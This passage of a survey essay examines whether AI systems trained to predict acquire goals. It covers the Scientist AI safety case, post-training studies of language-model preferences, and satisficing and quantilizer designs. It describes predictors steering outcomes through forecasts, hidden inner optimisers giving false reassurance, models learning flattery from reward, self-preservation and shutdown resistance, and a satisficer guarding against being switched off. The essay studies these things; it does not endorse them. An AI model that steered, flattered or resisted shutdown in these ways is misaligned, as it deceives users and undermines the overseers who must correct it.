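An exact posterior would take far too much computation, so an *explainer* helps approximate it. The explainer proposes statements that might bear on a question, and the predictor judges how likely each one is. For a mathematical conjecture, for instance, the explainer might propose several proof sketches. The predictor estimates whether the steps hold and how likely the conjecture is if they do, and the system averages the results. When somebody has claimed X, the explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations, so that the predictor practices judging facts as well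 as claims during training.

A *guardrail* decides whether to release an answer. The designers choose a harmful event H, and the predictor estimates the probability of H both with the answer released and with it withheld. The guardrail withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more, where the log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)). For example, if releasing the answer would raise the probability of H from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000, the log-odds would rise by about 1.1, so a guardrail with α = 0.5 would withhold it. This rule assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false for a system that monitors patients in intensive care.

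### Consequence invariance

Contextualisation should keep the predictor from picking up goals by imitating people, but training could also create goals by favouring predictors whose answers had welcome effects. The safety case therefore requires *consequence invariance*, which informally means that no part of training may favour or disfavour a predictor because of what its answers cause, or what somebody expects or wants them to cause.

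The predictor can still learn to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. Training can penalise it for misjudging whether a drug will cure patients, but must not reward it for getting patients cured. This rules out reinforcement learning from the real-world results of its answers. It also rules out saving several versions during training and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best after release.

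The formal definition uses symmetries of the future. Let σ be any one-to-one rearrangement of the possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves all prior probabilities. One example swaps heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin. Write σy for the statement that y becomes after the rearrangement, so that "tomorrow's toss lands heads" becomes "tomorrow's toss lands tails". Write σQ for the predictor that answers each question as Q would answer the rearranged one. For all such σ:

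- a predictor is consequence-invariant if Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx) for every question;
- an objective is consequence-invariant if J(Q) = J(σQ) for every predictor;
- a training process ν is consequence-invariant if ν(σQ_t | σQ_(t−1)) = ν(Q_t | Q_(t−1)), so that the chance of moving from one predictor to the next stays the same when σ rearranges both.

Bengio and colleagues prove that the exact posterior satisfies the first condition, and they require the Scientist AI's objective and training to satisfy the other two. They don't require every predictor produced during training to satisfy the first, because a partly trained predictor will make lopsided mistakes.

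One of their examples shows how this prevents steering. A number starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The published forecast influences the number, so any probability between 25% and 75% that it gives for an upward move becomes the true probability. A predictor with the goal of bringing the number to 5 could forecast 75% whenever the number was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above.

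One of the permitted rearrangements swaps up and down throughout the future. A consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts of an upward move at 3 and at −3 must therefore add up to 100%. The predictor steering towards 5 would forecast 75% at both, for a total of 150%, so it is not consequence-invariant.

A predictor that steers towards *zero* does not break the rule. It forecasts 75% at −3 and 25% at 3, which add up to 100%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this exception. They also acknowledge that the argument depends on a prior that treats mirrored forecasts as equally likely. The condition protects only against goals that some symmetry of the prior would change, and the real world may have few useful symmetries, since money, electricity and human trust have no obvious mirror images. The researchers have not yet worked out exactly how the formal condition relates to the informal rule,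 and they accept that testing for the condition from behaviour alone would be difficult.

The rule also covers only one training run at a time. Records of what the predictor's answers caused may later enter the next run's dataset as ordinary evidence. That seems harmless in itself, but if developers compared successive designs by how well they had served customers and built on the most successful, the developers themselves would be selecting for the consequences of the predictors' answers.

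### The safety bound

The central theorem of the safety case limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a chosen limit, A_safe, compared with never releasing an answer. The theorem says that, at every step of training,

P(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues define the two factors by sorting predictors into *loss bands*, each containing predictors with about the same value of J. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training multiplies that share within a band.

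Suppose, using invented numbers, that in each band at most one in a billion untrained predictors is dangerous, and that training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. The chance of ending up with a dangerous predictor is then at most one in a million. If training could make them a billion times more common, the bound would be 1 and therefore uninformative.

The proof takes only a few lines. The overall chance of danger is the average of the chances within each band, weighted by how likely the trained predictor is to be in that band. Each of those chances is at most C_bad × R_shell, so the average is too. The theorem's value therefore depends on how strong the arguments are that both factors are small.

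#### How rare are dangerous predictors?

Bengio and colleagues argue that R_shell should be small because serious harm requires many coordinated errors. They imagine the Scientist AI as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to seriously harm 100 healthy users, the predictor might have to misjudge 100 harmful messages to each of them as safe, or 10,000 messages in all. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be 0.01^10,000, or 10^−20,000.

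They present this as a rough illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the example's result depends almost entirely on errors being independent, and errors in a neural network often have a common cause. A predictor that failed to recognise flattery as a way of gaining influence might misjudge all 10,000 messages for the same reason. If 1% of predictors had that flaw, the share of dangerous ones would be close to 1%.

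An appendix gives a geometric argument that doesn't rely on independence. A predictor answers a vast number of questions, and only a small part of its possible errors matter for a particular harm. If the errors pointed in random directions, they would be extremely unlikely to concentrate on that small part. Bengio and colleagues concede that the argument can fail if the harmful errors lie in directions where predictors can vary widely without making their training score much worse. A shared blind spot is probably an error of this kind.

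They reduce this risk by requiring training to give substantial weight to questions about harm, so that mistakes on those questions noticeably raise J. This would help with known kinds of harm, but less with a manipulation technique that nobody had thought to ask about.

#### Does training favour dangerous predictors?

The argument for a small C_bad depends on consequence invariance. Since training never rewards a predictor for causing H, it does not directly select for predictors that would. It could still select for them by accident if some property that improves predictions also tended to make predictors dangerous.

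This is plausible for at least one property. To predict people and other AI systems well, a predictor has to work out what a planner would do. A network that can do this already contains much of what it would need to plan for itself, so better predictors might also be more dangerous. This is a reason not to treat any connection between predictive ability and danger as a coincidence, though it doesn't show that C_bad is large.

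#### What else the argument assumes

The theorem does not establish that even an exact posterior would be safe behind the guardrail. The guardrail checks answers one at a time, and many small risks can add up. If each answer could raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1, and the increases added, 100 answers could multiply the odds by about 22,000. Bengio and colleagues list safety behind the guardrail as a separate assumption that somebody would have to check for each use.

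The theorem also measures danger by the posterior's own estimates, so if the data don't reveal a hazard, an honest predictor may cause harm that the argument doesn't count. The argument assumes that nobody has rigged the prior or the data, and it doesn't cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or systems in which several predictors interact.

A weaker result does not depend on the claim about C_bad. As computation increases without limit, the predictor approaches the exact posterior, so if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the predictor eventually will be too. But real systems have limited computation, and the main theorem matters because it covers the imperfect predictors that people could build.

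Nobody can calculate R_shell or C_bad directly for a realistic network. Bengio and colleagues suggest training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar values of J. Finding many would refute a claim that R_shell is small, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them. They also propose testing whether details of training, such as the size of the updates, help identify dangerous predictors. If they do, that would suggest C_bad is large.

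The safety case reports no experiments. LawZero's *Research* page lists no test of the predictor, though it does list a study of whether existing language models detect noise in their own activations. The page may be out of date, since it also omits the safety case. Fornasiere and colleagues say that LawZero is building and evaluating the components at increasing scale.

LawZero's announcement of the safety case, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. The theorem supports the narrower claim that moving towards the posterior improves accuracy and leaves less room for coordinated deception. It doesn't show that a predictor trained under these restrictions would match the abilities of a system trained with rewards, and the safety case treats competitive performance as a separate matter.

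### Predictions that make themselves true

An accurate predictor may still have a choice to make if its forecasts affect what happens. Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing when customers trust it. If a respected system announces a 99% chance, customers withdraw their money and the chance really becomes 99%. Both forecasts are accurate once published. In the notation of the safety case, an accurate published forecast q satisfies

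q = Q(y | x, do(the system publishes q)),

where "do" means that the system actually takes this step, so that q takes account of its own effects.

Training a predictor on measured accuracy would favour the forecast that makes the bank fail. With the same logarithmic penalty as for the spam filter, a forecast of 5% gets an average penalty of 0.20, given the outcomes that follow from it. A forecast of 99% gets only 0.06, because it makes the bank's failure almost certain and therefore easier to predict. A predictor trained on such results could learn to cause bank runs without anyone intending it.

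Training the Scientist AI on conditional questions avoids this. The predictor learns to estimate how likely the bank would be to fail *if* the system published 5%, 99% or any other figure, and it is never rewarded based on the effects of publishing. Ordinary program code then selects which forecast to publish.

The designers have suggested several ways to choose between such forecasts. In the safety case, the code may prefer the forecast less likely to lead to harm, which is 5% here. Fornasiere and colleagues mention a rule that ignores consequences and picks the least certain forecast. That rule would also choose 5%, but only because of the numbers in this example. If the trusted bank had only a 0.5% chance of failing, 99% would be the less certain forecast, and the rule would choose it and cause the bank run.

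In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest asking the predictor what would happen if nobody saw its forecast. The answer would be 5%, and the predictor would have no choice to make. But because that answer assumes nobody sees the forecast, it could be badly wrong if publishing it changed people's behaviour. Reliably avoiding harm in these cases seems to require a preference about outcomes somewhere in the system. The safety case puts that preference in code that people can inspect.

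Training also doesn't favour any answer over another when a question assumes something with probability zero, because the posterior is then undefined. The 2025 proposal would have the system reject such questions, as well as those whose premises are extremely unlikely.

### Hidden goals and hidden beliefs

Training might also produce an *inner optimiser* inside the network, a goal-seeking process that nobody specified. It could predict accurately almost all the time and give false reassurance only when that served its goal. Consequence invariance doesn't rule this out, because it restricts only what training rewards, and a network containing an inner optimiser could still earn that reward.

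Bengio and colleagues reply that errors must form a coordinated pattern to cause H, and that the bound covers every predictor with that pattern, whether the errors come from an inner optimiser or from ordinary inaccuracy. This is correct, but the objection then applies to the two factors. In the chatbot example, a single goal in an inner optimiser would explain all 10,000 matching errors, so they would not be the incredible coincidence that makes the example seem safe. The important question is how often training produces such a goal, which the theorem can't be used to determine.

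A related problem is *eliciting latent knowledge*, which means getting a system's answers to reflect what it has learned. A network might contain information that a treatment is dangerous and still answer that it is safe. The designers hope to prevent this by making the system reason in ordinary language. The explainer states possible reasons, the predictor gives each one a probability, and training penalises inconsistent sets of probabilities. An explanation that sounds good but doesn't support the conclusion should therefore raise J.

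They acknowledge that this is only a partial solution, because the network may encode beliefs that it can't express in words. They argue that a dangerous inner optimiser would either be visible in the explanations or have to keep making coordinated errors, so the argument again depends on the bound.

The network might also learn the wrong meaning of "X is true", treating it as "well-informed people would say X". The designers expect the correct meaning to win because it explains more of the data more simply, including measurements, contradictions and claims by people who disagree. This argument is persuasive for chemistry, where measurements often contradict what people say. It is less persuasive where nearly everyone shares the same mistake and nobody has measured anything, because both meanings would then fit the records equally well. The proposed tests compare the system's answers to "X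 is true" and "somebody said X", and check whether its answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation.

### Turning the predictor into an agent

A user could still build an agent around the Scientist AI. In the 2025 proposal, Bengio and colleagues suggest having another copy of the Scientist AI check questions and answers for harm, and supporting this with laws and international treaties.

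Fornasiere and colleagues are optimistic that two restrictions might be enough for a public version. Users could ask only about facts, not about what somebody would say, and they could not ask how agents behave. For example, a chemist could not ask what an expert would do to make an illegal drug.

These two restrictions would not stop the simple loop of asking how likely a goal is after each possible action and then taking the action that makes it most likely. Those questions are factual and needn't mention an agent. The harm filter would have to catch the loop, even though each question might look harmless by itself. The restrictions would also block many legitimate questions, such as whether patients will keep taking a medicine.

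The safety case covers the predictor and explicitly excludes agents that people build around it. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on the wider controls such systems need, describes the Scientist AI as a complement to independent verification and operational controls across the whole system. The safeguards would also have to withstand the commercial pressure that Gwern describes.

### Where creative thought enters

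A system that only assigned probabilities could evaluate ideas but not generate them. In the Scientist AI, the explainer generates hypotheses, arguments and explanations. Fornasiere and colleagues call the explainer the *generator* and the predictor the *estimator*. The generator needn't be neutral and may even produce misleading or self-serving arguments, because the estimator evaluates them before they can have any effect.

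They compare this to proof systems in computer science, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. Checking a proof can be much easier than finding one, but judging whether a new drug or policy will cause harm ten years from now may be as hard as inventing it. The 2025 proposal requires a guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it guards. The estimator therefore can't be a simple checker, and the design depends on a very capable system being neutral.

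Checking that each statement is true would also not be enough. A generator with an agenda could mislead readers with a selection of true statements, such as every known side effect of a vaccine and none of its benefits. The guardrail would have to estimate how the whole explanation is likely to affect its readers.

The split allows for novelty. The estimator can estimate how likely a hypothesis is to be true, and training can favour explanations that improve predictions. But neither measures whether a hypothesis is interesting or worth a scientist's time, so a person still has to judge that.

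According to Fornasiere and colleagues, the system also has no drive to resolve uncertainty by intervening in the world, and users could not give it one. If two theories fit the evidence equally well, it averages their predictions and doesn't look for an experiment to decide between them.

The 2025 proposal is more ambitious and includes a component that generates experiments. It favours those with a high *information gain*, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about which theory is true. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and one gives a 90% chance that a chemical reaction will occur while the other gives 10%. Running the reaction would yield an expected 0.37 nats of information, out of the 0.69 needed to settle the question. If both theories predicted the same result, the experiment would yield none. People would decide which experiments to carry out.

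The component can be trained entirely on simulated results, so its training need not reward acting in the world. But it does favour gaining information, and Bengio and colleagues warn that designing real experiments could lead a system to tamper with its sources of information. Leaving the component out removes this risk, but the AI then can't choose what to investigate next. A larger system could still seek information, because a user could ask the predictor for the probability of each result under each theory, calculate the information gain and run the experiment with the highest gain.

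### Has the goal been removed or moved?

The causal test proposed by Kenton and colleagues gives different results for the predictor and the complete system. Suppose the effects of the predictor's answers changed and it was retrained on the new evidence. If consequence invariance works as intended, the retrained predictor would describe the new effects but wouldn't change its answers to take advantage of them. The predictor and its training would therefore not count as an agent that pursues outcomes through its answers.

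By the causal test, the predictor with its guardrail has the goal of avoiding H, because it responds to changes in what its actions would cause. Suppose it withholds information about a poison because releasing it would endanger people. If it were then told that somebody had discovered a cheap antidote, it might release the information. Bengio and colleagues agree that the guardrail is deliberately sensitive to consequences.

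The design therefore aims to move goals out of the predictor and into the code around it. If this works, it is an improvement, because people can read and change a rule in a program much more easily than a preference spread across a network's weights. The guardrail's goal is also modest, and since the guardrail can only release or withhold an answer, it has little opportunity to gather resources or protect itself.

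An agent would need a more ambitious goal, and LawZero says its current research includes agentic extensions. According to the safety case, a definition of harm that could withstand a system optimising against it would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The guardrail can work with an imperfect definition because the predictor isn't trying to get around it. But an agent searching for plans that the guardrail will approve may find the gaps in that definition, even if the predictor remains completely honest.

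## Do language models trained to predict acquire goals?

Existing language models offer a partial test of whether a system trained to predict stays free of goals. Developers start with a base model, which is trained only to predict text, and turn it into an assistant through further training, called post-training. Researchers can compare the two versions to look for goals that come from prediction and goals that come from post-training.

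Goal-like behaviour in a language model has at least three possible explanations. The model may have a stable preference, which should influence what it does across many situations. It may be playing a learned role, in which case a prompt that calls for a different character should change the behaviour. Or it may be persisting at a task it was given, as when researchers told a model to cross a maze. These explanations can overlap, since a role firmly fixed by training may be as hard to change as a preference.

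### Simulators and their characters

In *Simulators* (2022), Janus, a pseudonymous writer on AI alignment, argues that base models don't fit older categories such as agent and oracle. A base model doesn't seem to pursue any one goal across all its outputs, yet a suitable prompt makes it produce goal-directed behaviour. Janus compares the model to a law of physics, which governs both a person walking to a shop and a rock rolling downhill but has no goals. A base model is likewise a rule for continuing text, and the characters in the text (*simulacra*) can have goals that the rule doesn't have.

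If a prompt begins a debate between a vegan and a butcher, the model should, on this view, continue both sides equally well. A model with the goal of promoting veganism would give the butcher weaker arguments than real butchers make.

The analogy with physics is imperfect because the network must do some planning to predict a character who plans, even if the goal belongs to the character. The distinction between network and character also offers little protection once a scaffold carries out the character's decisions, since a simulated fraudster with access to email can send real emails.

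*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) considers how people might use a predictor safely by choosing what it predicts, for example by supplying the opening of a paper that solves a hard safety problem. One risk is that the supposed predictor is really a deceptive agent. Another is that a genuine predictor simulates a dangerous author, and this risk grows as users ask for less likely texts.

An invented example shows why. Suppose the predictor gives a 1% chance that a malign superintelligent AI is writing research papers in the world it is predicting. Such an AI would produce a brilliant solution with probability 10%, and human authors would do so with probability 0.01%. Given that the paper contains a brilliant solution, the chance that the AI wrote it is

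(0.01 × 0.1) / (0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001) = 0.91.

If the user had asked for an ordinary paper that either author was equally likely to write, the chance would have stayed at 1%.

### How prediction could bring goals in

Imitating humans is the most direct way for a language model to acquire goals. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system that imitates human goals could become more capable than any human, since many copies of it can run at once and exchange information quickly. In such a system, even an ordinary human instinct for self-preservation could be dangerous. This worry is compatible with the simulator view, because the danger is much the same whether the instinct belongs to the model or to a character it constantly plays.

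Language models might also acquire goals over repeated rounds of training. *Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs* gives a hypothetical example in which a model finds a good way to explain a formula. Many users learn the explanation and repeat it in papers and blogs, which then enter the next model's training data. Training on that data reinforces the computation that produced the explanation, because it now predicts more of the text. Over several runs, training could favour computations that make the world's writing more like their own output, even though each run rewards only prediction. The Scientist AI's rule of consequence invariance doesn't rule this out, because it covers only one run at a time. The strength of the effect would depend on how much of each new dataset came from earlier models.

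Training might also produce an inner optimiser. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, doubt that this happens easily. They describe language models before reinforcement learning as "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", and point out that very few dynamical systems optimise a fixed quantity. But a kind of system can be rare and still be easy for training to find, as systems that write grammatical French are. The likelihood of an inner optimiser depends more on whether goal-seeking computation helps a model predict text.

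### What post-training selects for

Post-training usually starts with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which the model still learns to predict text, but a much narrower kind: examples of good answers. Later stages select answers for their effect on a rater or their success at a task. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a separate reward model learns which answers people prefer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) skips the reward model and trains on pairs of better and worse answers. For mathematics and programming, developers can reward answers that pass an automatic check.

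Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026), in *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, give the usual formula for the quantity that reinforcement learning increases:

r(x, y) = r_φ(x, y) − β · [log π(y | x) − log π_ref(y | x)].

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, r_φ the reward model's score, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. The second term penalises the model for drifting away from its starting point, and β sets the size of the penalty. The policy with the highest average value is

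π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r_φ(x, y) / β).

Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 1% of its answers, flattering answers score one point more than the rest, and β is 0.2. Training then multiplies the odds of flattery by e⁵, or about 148, so the model flatters the user in 60% of its answers.

This policy has the same form as the ones MEG uses to represent a goal, except that it starts from the earlier model's habits instead of a uniform choice. Post-training therefore pushes a model towards behaviour that the goal of getting a high score predicts well. But the score is given to text, so a habit of writing flattering answers would score as high as a desire to be liked, just as different goals earn the same reward in the red doors example.

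Developers often don't know exactly what a reward model rewards. Obj-Disco, a method built by Chen and colleagues, tries to infer this from versions of a model saved during training. A second language model compares the versions' answers and proposes objectives in plain words, such as "increase response length". The method keeps the proposal that explains the most reward not yet explained, checks that other language models can score it reliably and that it follows a regular trend, then repeats the process. It produces a short list of weighted objectives.

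To test such a list, the researchers trained a fresh model on it. This model consistently earned more than 90% as much of the original reward as a model trained directly on that reward. People also compared the original model's answers with those of four others, and picked the model trained on Obj-Disco's list as the most similar 35.6% of the time, compared with 20.6% for the untrained base model. The list therefore captures some of what the original reward encourages, but a model can earn a similar reward without behaving the same way.

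In one case study, the reward model was supposed to favour helpful conversation. The Obj-Disco method found that it favoured specific practical advice (weight 0.35) and longer answers (0.27), but also greater permissiveness about illegal or unethical acts (0.08). The method found a misaligned objective in 58.8% of 34 trials, whereas a language model asked to guess the objectives from a sample never found one.

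These are objectives of the training process. A model that writes longer answers after training has learned a tendency, but this doesn't imply that it wants the world to contain longer answers. The method helps identify what post-training encourages, but finding out whether the model pursues it as a goal requires a separate test.

### The same model before and after post-training

Several studies find that post-training changes the opinions a model expresses. In *Value Drifts* (2025), a base model's answers about immigration were neutral and the finished model's were more supportive. Supervised fine-tuning caused most of the change in expressed values. The direction of change can differ between models. *Whose Norms?* (2026) examines conflicts between a person's preferences and cultural norms. Instruction training made Llama much more likely to favour the person's preferences and Qwen slightly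 more likely, while DeepSeek and Mistral moved towards the norms.

The choice of post-training data seems to matter more than post-training itself. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), models trained on a balanced set of examples mostly ended up with no strong preference for either of the two groups compared. This looks more like learning a role than discovering a goal, because the model comes to express the views in its examples.

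Berg and Kaiser (2026) studied something closer to motivation in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*. They found a direction in a model's activations that separates passages about contentment or relief from passages about distress or dread. They then had the model write about two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2", six times each. While the model processed one zone, they pushed its activations toward the positive or negative end of this direction. They switched this steering off before asking the model which zone it would like to continue in.

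Steering changes what a model writes, so the model might choose the zone with the happier description. To rule this out, the researchers used descriptions written without steering and steered the model only while it reread them. The text was then identical in every condition, and only the stored results of the model's internal processing differed. In five of the seven models tested, positive steering still made the model favour the steered zone, and negative steering made the model avoid it.

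The researchers also ran the same transcripts through four versions of OLMo-2-32B, 80 times each. The hidden effect was nearly absent in the base model and still small after supervised fine-tuning. It grew to almost its full size during preference training (DPO), and the final stage, reinforcement learning, reduced it slightly. But the direction for good and bad was almost the same in all four versions. Apparently the base model already represented the difference between good and bad, and preference training connected it to choice.

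A base model has had little training in answering direct questions, which could explain part of its weak response. The fine-tuned version has had that training, so the growth during DPO is better evidence that selecting preferred answers creates something like a preference.

Other results make it doubtful that the model was protecting its own interests. When the transcripts described visits by a woman called Maya, steering her visits shifted the model's choice about as much as steering its own visits did. The model also predicted that a third person, who had visited neither zone, would share the preference. The model seems to have learned that one zone was good, rather than that it had enjoyed itself there.

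In a final experiment, OLMo-2-32B could use a tool to remove steering. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, but on only 4–5% under positive steering and 7% under steering in random directions. It did not seek out positive steering significantly more often than a model that had experienced none. The model removed negative steering repeatedly, and more often when it was stronger, which is a reasonable sign of a stable preference. This behavior could also be part of the assistant role, if the model treats gloomy answers as a fault to correct.

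### Do models' preferences fit a utility function?

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and presented the options in both orders.

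They then fitted a utility function that allows for some randomness. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the model prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a value. If x has an average utility one unit higher and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

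In larger models, this utility function more accurately predicted choices it hadn't been fitted to. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, whereas random choices would produce cycles in 25%. The utility of a gamble was also closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes in larger models. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

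Some of the preferences were alarming. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives, and that its own wellbeing was worth more than a middle-class American's.

#### Criticism of the test

A test that forces a model to choose between two options can't show that the model has no preference. When Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, let GPT-4o say that it was indifferent, it valued lives in different countries equally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) let 24 models answer that two options were equal or that the choice depended on circumstances. Each model gave one of these answers to between 48.2% and 100% of the questions about its stated preferences.

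Mazeika and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They found that models often express indifference between two outcomes by always choosing "A", or always choosing "B", whichever outcome the letter stands for. Averaging over both orders of the options turns this pattern into a 50–50 split, and the utility function then fits much better.

But a slight preference can still produce a large exchange rate. The researchers modelled the utility of saving N lives as a · ln N + b, where b depends on the country. Suppose a is 0.2 for two countries and their values of b differ by 0.46. Saving one life in the favoured country then has the same utility as saving ten in the other, because 0.2 × ln 10 = 0.46. If the two variances add up to 1, a model with these utilities would choose to save one life in the favoured country over one in the other only 68% of the time. Most people would call that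 a weak tendency rather than a belief that some lives are worth ten times as much as others.

The evidence on stability is mixed. GPT-4o's rankings in *Utility Engineering* stayed similar across seven languages, different phrasings and long stretches of unrelated computer code. But Khan and colleagues found in opinion surveys that reversing the order of the answers, or asking for a number instead of words, often changed a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) also found, in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, that no single utility function fits models' estimates of how much a given person would pay for things, although those are judgements about somebody else's preferences.

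*Utility Engineering* also can't show what prediction alone produces, because the models it lists are all chat models. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that shared pre-training data explains why larger models' values become more alike, but similar post-training could have the same effect. A short round of fine-tuning changed the values of one small Llama model, raising its agreement with a simulated citizens' assembly from 73.2% to 90.6%.

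### Do the preferences motivate anything?

A model can rank outcomes consistently without that ranking affecting what it does when it isn't asked to rank them. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the forced-choice test, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of new choices.

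Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for an imaginary competition. The researchers told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome, which the model had earlier ranked either high or low. Three other language models judged the entries without seeing this promise. The researchers also varied the prompt in other ways to check that the models could do better or worse work and that the judges would detect the difference.

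| Comparison | Share of decided contests won by the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong appeal for effort against no appeal | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, even when the gap in utility was large. The prospect of saving 1,000 lives produced no better work than no prize at all. Letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either.

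A model might not believe that a sponsor will pay, and the experiment can't distinguish disbelief from indifference. But the models didn't ignore the promises, because their work got worse when the money was promised to harmful causes. The researchers had chosen causes that post-training probably discourages models from supporting, so this result is consistent with a learned role. Appealing for effort improved the work, which is best explained as a response to the assigned task. The forced choices show that models answer a type of question consistently, but not that they have a stable preference that guides their actions.

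Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most capable models, and preferences might matter more in other settings. Bengio and colleagues list self-preservation among the unintended goals that experiments have revealed. But a model that resists shutdown in a test may be playing a role or continuing a task that shutdown would interrupt.

Alexander (2023) argues in *Janus' simulators* that a post-trained assistant is still a simulator, which training has fixed in the role of one helpful and honest character, so whatever it says about itself is part of that role. This fits well with the weak effect of stated preferences, but less well with Berg and Kaiser's hidden steering, which changed choices without changing any of the text.

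### Consistent and random errors

A system that pursues the wrong goal should fail in a consistent direction, while one that pursues no goal should fail erratically. Hägele and colleagues used this idea to study how models go wrong. They gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. The model's *error-incoherence* is the share of its error that comes from variance.

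If reaching the cheese counts as 1 and missing it as 0, a mouse that succeeds 80% of the time has an average squared error of 0.2. Its bias² is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so variance makes up 80% of the error, and that share is its error-incoherence. A mouse that always misses has an error-incoherence of 0%. In general, when the result is simply success or failure, error-incoherence equals the success rate. High error-incoherence is therefore compatible with having a clear goal but reaching it unreliably, and low error-incoherence may reflect a lack of skill instead of a wrong goal.

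The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more random as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This could be because harder tasks need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared long and short attempts at the same task. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were considerably more random.

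Model size had a less uniform effect. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and more random errors on the hardest ones, though the second trend was less clear. Averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers. Agents often can't use this method because they may be unable to undo an action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues trained small models to predict, token by token, the steps of an optimiser searching for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, their bias fell faster than their variance, so they learned the correct target sooner than they learned to reach it reliably. Although trained only to predict, the models moved towards a target when they ran on their own output. Whether such a model is an optimiser or only simulates one makes little practical difference if it never does anything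 else.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may resemble industrial accidents more than the determined pursuit of a wrong goal. They mainly studied how steadily models persist at assigned tasks, and the models they tested are now old. Their main tasks also had clear right answers, which training had presumably rewarded. Where a reward favours the wrong outcome, they expect consistent errors to dominate instead as models improve.

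## Designs that limit goals instead of removing them

Some researchers accept that a useful system will have a goal and try to limit how it pursues it. They have proposed limiting how good an outcome the system seeks, how strongly it favours the best actions, how far ahead its training rewards it for looking, and which outcomes it compares.

### Settling for good enough

The economist Herbert Simon used the word *satisficing* for aiming at an acceptable outcome instead of the best one. On the standard definition, a satisficer tries options until it finds one whose value exceeds a set *aspiration level*, then keeps choosing that option. *Guaranteed satisficing and finite regret* (2018) turns this definition into an algorithm. Satisficing changes how much the system aims for. For example, a mouse that needs only one piece of cheese a day has no reason to look for a second.

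The aspiration level has to be realistic. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) shows that exploration does not stabilize when the level is too high.

The bigger safety problem is that the rule doesn't determine which acceptable option the system picks. Suppose a system has to earn at least $1,000. A modest investment would do, but so would a scheme that crashes the stock market, and the system may find that scheme first. It might also build a second system that maximises profit, since that system would very likely earn at least $1,000.

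A system that maximises its probability of earning $1,000 is worse still, because it might guard against people who could switch it off just to raise that probability from 99% to 99.9%.

*Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (2024) instead proposes aiming for an expected value inside a target range, so that overshooting can also count as a miss. But a reckless gamble can still have an expected value inside that range, so this doesn't rule out extreme plans either.

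### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise way to limit how hard a system pursues its goal without changing the goal. A *quantilizer* starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions a person might take in the same situation. It ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the best fraction, q. With q = 1 it imitates the person, and as q shrinks it approaches the best action the person might ever take.

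*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. The pick is very likely to be safe, even though nobody has checked each apple.

The limit on harm follows from the definition. Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Actions in the best fraction become 1/q times as likely as before, and the others drop to zero. An action on the borderline falls somewhere in between. So for every action

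Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q.

If c(a) is the harm an action does, and is never negative, then

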